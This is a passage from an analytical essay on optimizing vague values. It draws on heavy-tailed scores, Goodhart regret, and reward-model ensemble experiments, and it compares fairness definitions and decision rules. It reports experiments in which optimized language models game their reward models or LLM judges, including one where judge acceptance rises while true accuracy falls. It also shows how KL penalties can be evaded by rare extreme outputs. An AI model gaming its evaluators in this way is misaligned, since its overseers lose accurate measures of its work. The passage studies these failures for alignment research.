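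A defect confined to the top thousandth of options has little effect until a search covers roughly a thousand of them. Even a reassuring comparison of the ministry's two formulas on 500 plans would therefore be little evidence about the best of a million. How much worse the problem gets with scale depends on the tail of the distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a family of distributions in which the highest of n values grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from a thousand options to a million doubles log n, which multiplies the highest value by about 1.4 if θ is 2, as for a normal distribution, and by 4 if θ is one half. As the search widens, the heavier-tailed part of the score increasingly determines which option wins.

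Developers often try to avoid such trouble by keeping a system close to its ordinary behaviour. When they train a language model to maximize a learned measure of human approval, they usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the model's outputs has moved from that of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the measure has a heavy tail. Under the power law above, a system could behave as it always did 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise pick an option with an own part of more than 10,000. Its average score under f would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.02 and its average score under g would hardly change. Zhang and colleagues show that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which counts rare but drastic departures more heavily, can limit such gains for many heavy-tailed distributions. The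 family they study does not include power laws.

### Two formulas that agree about ordinary lives

Sharpenings can also disagree without any randomness. Suppose that a good life requires both company and solitude, but the concept doesn't settle how far one can replace the other. A planner divides one unit of a person's time between company (a) and solitude (b). One formula gives the score as 0.51a + 0.49b, which lets one replace the other almost one for one. Another gives it as √(ab), which requires some of each.

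| Company | Solitude | 0.51a + 0.49b | √(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.502 | 0.490 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.506 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.510 | 0 |

The two formulas give most ordinary lives nearly the same score. When company takes up between 40 and 60 percent of a person's time, the scores never differ by more than about 0.012. But a system that maximizes the weighted sum will eliminate solitude, because an hour of company always counts for slightly more than an hour of solitude, however little solitude is left. The square-root formula gives the resulting life zero out of a possible 0.5. A system that maximizes √(ab) leads to far less regret under the weighted sum, because it chooses an equal split, which scores 0.50 out of a possible 0.51.

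In the earlier example of pleasure and novelty, changing the exponents from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score by no more than about 8 percent of the best score, because every formula in that range required some of each good. A disagreement over whether one good can replace another can cause a much larger loss than a disagreement over their weights. A life without any solitude may be clearly bad, which would make the weighted sum inadmissible, but testing the formula on ordinary lives would not reveal this.

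The damage also depends on how resources turn into goods. In the table, each unit of solitude that the planner gives up yields one unit of company. If returns diminish instead, so that the feasible combinations are those with a² + b² ≤ 1, the weighted sum is highest at about 0.72 of company and 0.69 of solitude. The square-root formula scores this combination at 0.7068, and the highest score it gives any feasible combination is 0.7071, so almost nothing is lost. Extreme outcomes are more likely when a system can convert resources from one use to another at a constant rate, as with Carlsmith's hedonists, who could turn any matter into either kind of pleasure.

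The lost solitude resembles what happens when an objective leaves something out entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Every attribute uses limited resources and has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by taking resources from that attribute.

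Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to their lowest level. If that level is zero, the total is about 14.1.

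A second theorem covers when such omissions can do arbitrarily large harm. Its main condition, compactness, roughly means that an attribute can change without limit only if the world runs out of resources or becomes worse than any given level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only if omitted attributes can fall far enough, and sometimes they can't. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, and an objective can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

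In one of Neth's examples, the value of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The regret is 2.39 wherever the world started, but the outcome is an improvement if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, and a loss if it started with 3 of each, for a total of 6.

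Neth proposes two replacements for compactness, one that guarantees regret and one that guarantees an outcome worse than the status quo. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best feasible state has some omitted feature above its lowest level. The second, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest level today and reducing it to that level would always make things worse than they are now. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on an ordering of states, which may be incomplete. Both conditions can therefore be applied with another sharpening in place of the true value, even if the two sharpenings have no common scale.

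The weighted sum of company and solitude leaves nothing out, though, so these results don't apply to it directly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that include everything people care about but trade those things off differently than people would. They use the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. They prove that every outcome on the frontier is the unique maximum of some objective that increases with every attribute. So if people would hate one of those outcomes, optimizing some objective that includes everything they care about will still lead to it. In their example, a restaurant's system optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

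In the example of company and solitude, every split lies on the frontier, including the one with no solitude. The theorem doesn't strictly cover √(ab), because √(ab) doesn't increase with company when solitude is zero. Adding 0.01 to each good before multiplying fixes this and changes little. The life without solitude then scores 0.10, while the best possible score is 0.51.

Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that such objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Admissible sharpenings are also a much smaller group than all increasing functions. If the admissible weights for pain run from 0.2 to 0.4, many plans on the frontier do not score highest under any admissible formula. But a vague value leaves trade-offs open, so this result bears more directly on sharpenings than another theorem in the same work, which shows that an objective can agree with human values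 almost everywhere and still give its highest score to the worst possible world. No admissible sharpening could do that, because the worst possible world is a clear case.

### When divergence changes the choice

Steiner's reader was right that an inflated score needn't change which option is best, as long as the sharpenings differ evenly across options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a measure that equals the true reward plus a constant. This measure overstates the reward of every option but ranks them correctly, so searching harder can't do harm. The same is true on average if every option's score shrinks by the same fraction under the other sharpening.

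Uneven divergence can reverse the ranking. An option's reliability is the fraction of its score that we should expect to carry over to another sharpening. Suppose a familiar option scores 3 with a reliability of 0.9, and an exotic one scores 5 with a reliability of 0.2. Their expected scores under the other sharpening are 2.7 and 1.0. The system picks the exotic option because it scores higher, but this is the wrong choice by the other standard. The exotic option would have to score more than 13.5 to be the better choice under both. The arithmetic is the same as in the Bayesian correction for the ordinary curse, but the result is a prediction of the score under a second sharpening, not an estimate of a true value.

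An option that scores 1.0 is still better than average, so the reversal causes regret but doesn't necessarily make the outcome poor. If the familiar option is the status quo, however, the system has replaced something worth 2.7 with something worth 1.0.

Exotic options may be worse on average and still win a large enough search. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a similar contest between correct and incorrect answers to a question, when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, and that the worse group has a mean lower by D and a standard deviation larger by S. The best of the worse group catches up with the best of the other when the number of options is roughly

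exp(D² / 2S²).

If familiar plans have a standard deviation of 1, exotic plans have one of 2, and the difference in means is 4, the formula gives about 3,000 options in each group. This is only a first approximation, and a more exact calculation gives a figure closer to 20,000. If the exotic plans have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead, the formula gives about 80 trillion. Small differences in spread therefore determine whether a realistic search will ever be large enough that the top-scoring option tends to be exotic.

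The problem is worst when the sharpenings diverge most on the options with the lowest shared part. Suppose the system is looking for a score of 10. An option with a shared part of 2 and an own part with a standard deviation of 1 needs a fluctuation of eight standard deviations to reach it. An option with a shared part of −2 and an own part with a standard deviation of 3 needs only four, which is vastly more likely. Gui and colleagues prove that under such conditions a large enough search ends with a choice that is worse on average than a random one, even though all the errors are normally distributed. In one of their simulations of this kind, the measure had an overall ranking accuracy of 0.83, but the search still led to a bad choice.

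The search can fail even when the errors are unbiased for every option. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true value is normally distributed and only options within one standard deviation of the average have any error. The highest scores then come from these middling options, so the chosen option's true value stays low however long the search continues. They give its limit as zero, but Gui and colleagues' reasoning about normal errors implies it should be one standard deviation above average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Stronger optimization then drives the goal down to its minimum.

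Whether vague values behave like this depends on how much the exotic options contain of whatever the concept leaves unsettled, because that is what makes their scores unreliable. Reliability will often decline with distance from the familiar range, but strangeness alone doesn't lower it. The ministry's two formulas give the same score to a bizarre new treatment that adds no pain, but different scores to an old-fashioned operation that adds a great deal of pain.

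### Conditions for a gap, for large regret and for a poor outcome

The three measures are related algebraically. For any option x, let d(x) = f(x) − g(x) be the difference between its scores under the two sharpenings. As before, the system chooses i, which scores highest under f, while j scores highest under g.

The gap, d(i), is positive whenever f scores the chosen option i higher than g does. If the sharpenings are exchangeable, the gap is positive on average as long as there is some chance that g ranks another option above i. Correlated scores make the gap smaller but don't remove it.

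Since f(i) is at least f(j), the regret has an upper limit:

g(j) − g(i) ≤ d(i) − d(j).

Large regret is therefore possible only if the sharpenings disagree much more about the option that f favours than about the one that g favours. A difference that is the same for every option cancels out. If the sharpenings never differ by more than δ on any option, regret can't exceed 2δ. For life support at a weight of 0.4, the limit is 20,000 points and the actual regret is 15,000. Heavy tails, substitutable goods and uneven reliability can all make d(i) large while d(j) stays small.

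For a poor outcome, let s be the baseline, such as the present budget, and suppose that the system could have left it in place. The chosen option is worse than s under g exactly when

d(i) − d(s) > f(i) − f(s).

For the outcome to be poor, the added disagreement has to be larger than the improvement under f. Life support improves on the present budget by 80,000 points at 0.2, and the formulas disagree about it by 20,000, so it is still an improvement at 0.4. The harsh drug improves on the budget by only 10,000 points with the same disagreement, so it is a poor outcome. Moving from an equal split of company and solitude to constant company gains 0.01 under the weighted sum and adds 0.51 of disagreement. The risk of a poor outcome is therefore greatest when the present state is already close to the best that f allows and the system makes a drastic change for a small remaining gain.

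## What experiments with reward models and measures of fairness show

No published experiment appears to have tested the question directly, by optimizing several admissible definitions of one vague value harder and harder and scoring each result under all the others. The nearest evidence comes from research on language models and on fairness. Researchers who train language models have compared learned measures of human approval, which often diverge under optimization, but seldom because the value behind them is vague. Fairness researchers have compared rival formulas that do differ in meaning, but these conflict even without much optimization.

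### Reward models as stand-ins for sharpenings

A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and a possible answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They then adjust the network until the preferred answers tend to score higher. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

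1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so two reward models can fit the same choices equally well and still use scales with different zero points.

Developers optimize against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

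People can compare only a limited range of answers. Many scoring functions fit their choices about equally well, and the data don't determine which one to use for an answer unlike any that people saw. Reward models trained on the same data therefore rank familiar answers similarly but may rank strange ones differently. In this way they are a little like the sharpenings of a vague value. The likeness is imperfect, because people might have a clear opinion about a strange answer that nobody showed them.

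### Twenty-five models with the same data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing documents without factual errors. They first pretrained five language models on general text, varying only the random seed, which determined each model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learned from. They then trained each of the five on each task's data five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task. They did this at each of three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

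The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest models for the Reddit task predicted people's choices 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them chose the best of several summaries, as these averages for the largest models show.

| Summaries searched | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
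|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With 64 summaries, the gap between models with different pretraining is 0.53. These models differ only by chance, so they are exchangeable and the average regret is also 0.53. Models that had no part in choosing the winning summary still score it at 2.35, compared with 0.67 for a summary picked at random.

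The table also allows a rough check of the theory. The search raises the chooser's score by 2.21 and the other models' score by 1.68, or 76 percent as much, and this share is the same at every size of search from two summaries to 64. A constant share is expected if scores are normally distributed with a correlation of about 0.76, whereas heavy-tailed disagreement would make the share fall as the search grew. For the conversation task and the smaller models, the share stays between 74 and 84 percent and falls only slightly. These results support the view that the damage is limited, though a search of 64 answers would probably miss a defect that affects one answer in a thousand.

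The winning summaries scored well with every model, but the models' top choices seldom matched. Two of the largest models with different pretraining ranked the same summary first out of 64 only 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for two that shared their pretraining.

Reinforcement learning applies more optimization pressure. Eisenstein and colleagues used it to optimize against reward models of three sizes, then scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they used the smallest model on the Reddit task and gradually weakened the penalty, the score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 and then fell to −1.78, so the most heavily optimized system scored worse than the one they had barely changed. When they used the largest of the three, the score kept rising, from −0.74 to 1.73.

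The same procedure can thus produce the disaster that Steiner's view predicts or the moderate loss that Grace expects, depending on the reward model. The smallest reward model predicted people's choices correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the judging model. The smallest model's failure is therefore better evidence about optimizing an inaccurate measure than about optimizing one of several equally acceptable ones.

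Scoring each answer with an ensemble of five models helped. In best-of-64 sampling with the largest models, the summary that a single model chose beat an ordinary summary 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3 percent when they shared pretraining and 90 percent when their pretraining differed. Under the heaviest reinforcement learning with the smallest models, the ensemble with different pretraining still did badly, but its score fell to −0.82 instead of −1.78.

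Ensembles of five reward models did not prevent changes that all five models scored as improvements. In the conversation task, about 8 percent of the answers that people had compared were lists, but after training about half of the system's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries from a system trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The comparison between reward models and sharpenings fails here. An outcome that is good under every admissible sharpening of a value is clearly good, but one that scores well with five reward models may not be, because all five may have learned the same mistake from the same data. Disagreement between the models is equally hard to interpret, because changing the random seed doesn't amount to choosing a different standard for a good summary. Two models trained with different seeds may give different scores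 to a summary that everyone would call bad, and similar scores, by chance, to a borderline one.

### The gold model is one more model

To measure how far optimization goes wrong, researchers need something to use as the truth. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a method that is now common, in which a large "gold" reward model labels pairs of answers in place of human judges. Researchers train smaller "proxy" models on those labels, then optimize for a proxy's score and track the gold score, which often rises for a while and then falls.

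Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained each proxy on answers to 46,000 requests. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. They trained the proxies in groups of five, whose members differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Their best-of-n searches chose from up to 12,500 answers, compared with at most 64 in Eisenstein's.

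The gold score didn't decline in these searches when the system took the lowest of the five proxies' scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among them. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the same methods reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original model. With a single proxy, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance was worse.

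Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxy reward models disagreed. With clean labels, reinforcement learning on the models' average score alone nearly tripled the variance between their scores. Adding a penalty for disagreement kept the increase small. The increase without a penalty supports one part of Steiner's argument, that a system that maximizes a score can drift toward answers on which the models disagree, even though nobody rewards disagreement.

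The gold model counts as the truth only because researchers choose to treat it that way. It is another network trained on human preferences, and a different choice could give a different result. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two models that might each serve as the standard of quality. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where answers that one model scored highly tended to score low with the other. Two researchers who each used a different one of these models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether optimization had made the answers better or worse.

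The proxies in gold experiments learn to imitate the gold model, so any departure from it is an error. The ministry's weight of 0.4 for pain, by contrast, isn't a failed attempt to match 0.2. Gold experiments therefore don't compare two sharpenings. A fall in the gold score shows that optimizing one scoring function can lower another that usually agrees with it, but not how often this happens when both functions are acceptable from the start.

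Some experiments avoid the difficulty by using questions with definite answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems and rewarded them when another language model, the judge, accepted their answers. With one judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of answers accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the model's true accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100 percent and accuracy fell to 2 percent. Even the strongest of the main judges accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were more skilled at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69).

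The sum 5 + 8 + 28 has one correct answer, so Wang's results are a clear case of what Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart. A more accurate judge would fix that problem, but it couldn't settle a choice between two definitions of welfare that are both accurate.

### Which errors a panel of judges can reveal

Afrin and Shihab work out mathematically when averaging several judges protects against optimization. They write the score that judge j gives an answer as

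score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is a constant for that judge and request, and eⱼ is an error that varies from answer to answer. Suppose that there are J judges, that every judge's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in the judges' average then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If ρ is 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², as much as 1.6 independent judges would. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only two independent judges. In one of the tests on real reward models, a panel of four from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

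They also bound the harm that a search can do. Suppose the error in the average has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. A search over K answers then has an expected regret of at most

2√(2v · ln K).

The proof resembles that of the earlier bound on regret in terms of d(i) and d(j), so here too a second sharpening can replace q. The "error" is then the difference between the two sharpenings, after removing any constant difference. For the earlier example of 1,000 options and normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.8, the bound is 4.70. The actual average regret was 0.65, so the bound is valid but very loose. It also does not cover heavy-tailed differences, which are more dangerous.

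They also show that no analysis of the scores alone can detect errors that all the judges share, since disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with each judge overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases.

This result matters less than it seems to when the value is vague, because q cancels out of the difference between two sharpenings. Shared errors remain a problem in clear cases, such as when every reward model scores an answer highly because it is needlessly formatted as a list.

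In their most careful test on real models, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and compared every panel that could be formed from five judges. Compared with a typical single judge, the full panel picked a correct answer for 2.8 percent more of the problems (with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its choices less. But it picked a correct answer for only 10 percent of the problems, and for another 27 percent it picked a wrong answer when at least one of the 32 was correct. They also tried to compute a guarantee for this task that doesn't assume normal-like tails. With 80 pairs of answers the guarantee was too weak to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

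### Love, freedom and scores that transfer

Some differences between reward models look more like differences in values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, and a vocabulary has 128,000 to 256,000 of them, so this was an exhaustive search over a large set of options. One developer had built two of the models with the same preference data but different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

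Neither answer is a clear mistake, so the two models resemble rival sharpenings more closely than two random seeds do. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency across the ten models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five words about close relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. Since words about relationships score well with both, the top-scoring option under one may still score highly under the other, and the regret would then be small.

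They also trained their own models to see whether more preference data would remove the difference. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the Gemma and Llama versions close together, and that wasn't enough for models built on a third family, Qwen. This suggests a rough test for telling vagueness from missing evidence. If more information about people's preferences removes a disagreement, those preferences had probably settled the question all along. Vagueness is a better explanation if the disagreement remains however much information we add. Other patterns in the scores are plain errors, such as the very low scores that some of the ten models gave to words for minority groups.

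When optimization is milder, gains under one judge often carry over to others. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) searches for better instructions for a language model, using a Llama model as the judge. Its instructions beat those of a rival method by 0.18 points with the original judge and stayed ahead with judges from other model families. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research assistant's score by 0.069 with judges from one company, and by 0.129 when a model from another company judged the same 12 tasks. These systems adjust only the wording of instructions, and the judges mostly assess whether an answer is relevant and well supported. Reasonable standards for those qualities rarely conflict.

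A high overall correlation between judges can be misleading. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a cheap judge with a stronger one and found a correlation of 0.84 across all answers, but only 0.54 among answers to the same request. Both judges may give high scores to every answer to an easy request, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between those answers. For the ministry, the relevant comparison is likewise among the plans it could fund with this year's budget.

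### Two exact definitions of fairness

Fairness in risk prediction already has exact but competing definitions. Suppose the ministry can pay for extra visits to patients who are likely to relapse, and its system labels each patient "high risk" or "low risk". One definition, calibration, requires each label to mean the same chance of relapse in every group. Another requires every group to have the same rate of false alarms among patients who would stay well, and the same rate of missed cases among patients who would relapse.

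If the groups relapse at different rates, no system can satisfy both definitions unless it predicts perfectly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Alexandra Chouldechova proved versions of this result in 2016. For two labels the proof is short. Let p be a group's relapse rate, t the share of relapsing patients whom the system labels high risk, and a the share of other patients whom it labels high risk. Among patients with the high-risk label, the share who relapse is

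pt / (pt + (1 − p)a).

If t and a are the same in both groups but p differs, this share differs unless the system raises no false alarms. If it raises none, the share who relapse among patients labeled *low-risk* differs, unless the system also catches every relapse.

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 500 relapse in A and 200 in B. In both groups, 60 percent of high-risk patients and 10 percent of low-risk patients relapse. The labels are therefore calibrated, and 800 patients in A and 200 in B must have the high-risk label. The ministry could instead use the same predictions to equalize the error rates. For example, it could offer visits to about 82 percent of the high-risk patients in A, chosen at random, and to all the high-risk patients in B and a random 47 percent of the low-risk patients there.

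| | Calibrated labels | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in A | 64% | 53% |
| False alarms in B | 10% | 53% |
| Missed relapses in A | 4% | 21% |
| Missed relapses in B | 40% | 21% |
| Share of selected patients who relapse in A | 60% | 60% |
| Share of selected patients who relapse in B | 60% | 27% |

Each policy is perfect by its own definition, but by these measures alone it does poorly by the other, worse than offering visits to everyone. Offering everyone a visit gives equal error rates, because every patient who stays well gets a false alarm and no relapse is missed. Under the calibrated labels, false-alarm rates differ by 54 points. When everyone is offered a visit, 50 percent of the selected patients in A relapse and 20 percent in B, a difference of 30 points. Under the policy with equal error rates, the difference is 33 points.

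The conflict shrinks as the groups become more alike. If B's relapse rate were 45 percent, the same calibrated labels would give false-alarm rates of 64 percent for A and 51 percent for B, and would miss 4 percent of relapses in A and 7 percent in B. The theorem rules out only exact agreement. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that inconsistencies between definitions need not prevent people from building responsible AI systems.

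A few studies optimize one measure and score the results by another. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds decision rules that offer the best trade-offs between predictive accuracy and predictive fairness, then evaluates them by how much they benefit the decision maker and the people affected. They do worse than rules optimized directly for those benefits. How hard it is to reconcile the goals depends on which rules are allowed. In its example, rules that may treat groups differently keep about 98 percent of the decision maker's maximum benefit under a standard of fairness inspired by John Rawls. A single rule for everyone can't come close to equal benefits without a large loss.

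*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates fairness in decisions from fairness in their consequences. It reports that the two kinds of fairness and overall benefit typically conflict, so a single policy rarely maximizes all three. A method that aims at all three together still does well on each, with modest compromises.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) comes closest to the comparison the question requires, because it scores simulated hiring policies on eight measures, with zero as the best possible score on each. Among the policies trained for one particular objective, the one that does best on that objective scores −1.1 on statistical parity, which compares hiring rates between groups, while another scores −6.2. On predictive parity, which compares how often the people selected from each group turn out to be suitable, the first policy scores −14.7 and the second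 does better, at −9.3. Which policy is fairer can therefore depend on the definition of fairness, though these figures don't show what happens as optimization gets stronger.

Calibration and equal error rates conflict even in ordinary hospitals with ordinary data, unlike the sharpenings that Alexander and Steiner describe. The theorem proves that regret is sometimes unavoidable, but not that a more powerful search makes it worse. Some people would also deny that both definitions are acceptable readings of fairness, so for them the example shows a disagreement rather than a vague value.

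### An experiment that would test the question

A better experiment could use the Reddit task. A good summary is short and covers the main points, but nothing settles how many extra words are justified to include one more point. Researchers could write a dozen exact definitions that answer this differently. Some would differ only in the penalty per word, and others in the form of the rule, such as whether brevity can make up for a missing point. The examples of company and solitude suggest that differences in form will do more damage than differences in weight.

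A panel of readers would first check that each definition gets the clear cases right. The cases should include both ordinary summaries and strange ones, such as a single word or a copy of the whole post. Otherwise a definition might pass because nobody had tested it where it fails, and the experiment would again measure an ordinary mistake.

The researchers would then label the same pairs of summaries under each definition and train several reward models per definition, with different seeds and different pretraining. Differences between models trained on the same definition show how much divergence comes from chance, and only divergence beyond that amount is evidence that the definitions themselves disagree. Where possible, people or a program should also apply the definitions directly to the final summaries, so that errors in the reward models aren't mistaken for disagreements between definitions.

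Next they would optimize each definition at increasing strength. They could start with best-of-n searches over two summaries and go up to 10,000 or more, then use reinforcement learning with weaker and weaker penalties. This is practical for small models. Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 requests in about 700 hours on one type of graphics processor. At every strength, they would score each result under all twelve definitions. The resulting 12-by-12 table would show the gap on a common scale. It would also give an estimate of the regret, because optimizing a definition directly shows what score the same search could have reached under it.

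Judging whether an outcome is poor would require more than one baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that comparison with a single reference policy can't distinguish a result that is barely worse than the reference from one that is far worse. Summaries from the unoptimized system and from a competent person would be reasonable baselines, with a deliberately useless summary to mark the bottom of the scale.

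If Steiner is right, optimizing one definition should at first raise the score on a rival definition, then push it below the baselines as the optimization gets stronger. If the damage is usually limited, the rival definition's score should level off above the baselines or keep rising, but more slowly than the optimized score. Either result would be consistent with the view that there is nothing to overestimate.

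## Whether judging by many sharpenings at once avoids the problem

The proposed experiment scores each result under every definition only after the system has optimized one of them. The ministry could instead apply all the definitions before choosing a plan. Its system would score each plan at every admissible weight for pain, then choose based on all the scores. How well this protects people depends on how the system combines the scores, and sensible ways of combining them can lead to very different choices.

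### Three meals and ten sharpenings

Steiner gives the example of someone who makes ten models of her own taste in food. Nine rate a meal 2 out of 10, while the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. He thinks she would probably be tempted to try the meal.

Suppose the ten models are all admissible sharpenings of "a good dinner", and call the tempting meal the mystery dish. She could also have an omelette, which scores 8 under all ten, or a pizza, which scores 9 under the first nine and 3 under the tenth.

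| Rule | Mystery dish (M) | Omelette (O) | Pizza (P) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 101.8 | 8 | 8.4 | M |
| Highest worst score | 2 | 8 | 3 | O |
| Smallest largest regret | 7 | 992 | 997 | M |
| Highest average after rescaling | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | P |
| Not dominated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any |
| Best under some sharpening | Yes | No | Yes | M or P |

The average and regret rules pick the mystery dish because the tenth sharpening uses such large numbers. Even if the diner gave that sharpening only 1 percent of the weight, the mystery dish would still have the highest average. Rescaling removes this advantage by setting each sharpening's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. The pizza then gets 1 from nine sharpenings and 0 from the tenth.

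Dominance rules out an option only if some other option scores at least as high under every sharpening and higher under at least one. Here it rules out nothing. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares rules of this kind for people who can't settle on one exact probability. The same rules work with sharpenings in place of probabilities. One of the stricter rules allows only options that are best under at least one probability. With sharpenings, this rule excludes the omelette, which no sharpening ranks first.

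The omelette is excluded, even though it is good under all ten sharpenings, because the diner can do better by drawing lots. With a 5 percent chance of the mystery dish and a 95 percent chance of the pizza, her expected score is 8.65 under each of the first nine sharpenings and 52.85 under the tenth, so the lottery beats the omelette under all ten.

Troffaes gives a similar example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. The worst-case rule picks an option that pays 2.35 either way. But choosing at random between two other options, with chances of 20 and 80 percent, gives an expected payment of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Troffaes suggests that perhaps we should not consider the safe option optimal.

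The diner may still prefer the omelette if she wants a dinner that is good under every sharpening. The draw has an attractive expected score, but it will leave her with either a pizza that scores 3 under the tenth sharpening or a mystery dish that scores 2 under the other nine.

The example also assumes that the ten sharpenings share a scale, although a score of 1,000 out of 10 suggests they don't. If we divide the tenth sharpening's scores by 100, the average rule picks the pizza and the worst-case rule picks the mystery dish. If sharpenings have no common unit, the choice would depend on an arbitrary conversion. Dominance and the comparison between the lottery and the omelette avoid this problem because they only require comparing scores within a single sharpening.

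Rescaling solves the problem of units but makes the result depend on which meals are on the menu. Suppose the restaurant adds spoiled oysters, which score −991 under the first nine sharpenings and 3 under the tenth. On the new scale, the other three meals all score close to 1 under those nine, so the tenth decides between them. The mystery dish now averages 0.99, and the omelette and the pizza 0.90. The diner switches from pizza to the mystery dish because of oysters that she would never order. A search through millions of health plans will certainly include some terrible ones. The ministry should therefore fix its scales using chosen outcomes, such as the present budget and a clearly better one, rather than the worst and best plans the search finds.

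### Uncertainty about a fact and indeterminacy

Steiner argues that whether to average depends on why there are several models. Suppose exactly one of the ten models is true, and each is equally likely to be. The mystery dish then has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000, and its expected value of 101.8 makes it an excellent bet. The diner should update her probabilities as she learns more and choose the meal with the highest expected value.

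If no fact makes one model correct, the weights cannot be probabilities that a model is correct. She can still calculate the average, but it is no longer the expected value of a bet she might win. A weight of 10 percent on the tenth sharpening means only that she has decided to count it that much.

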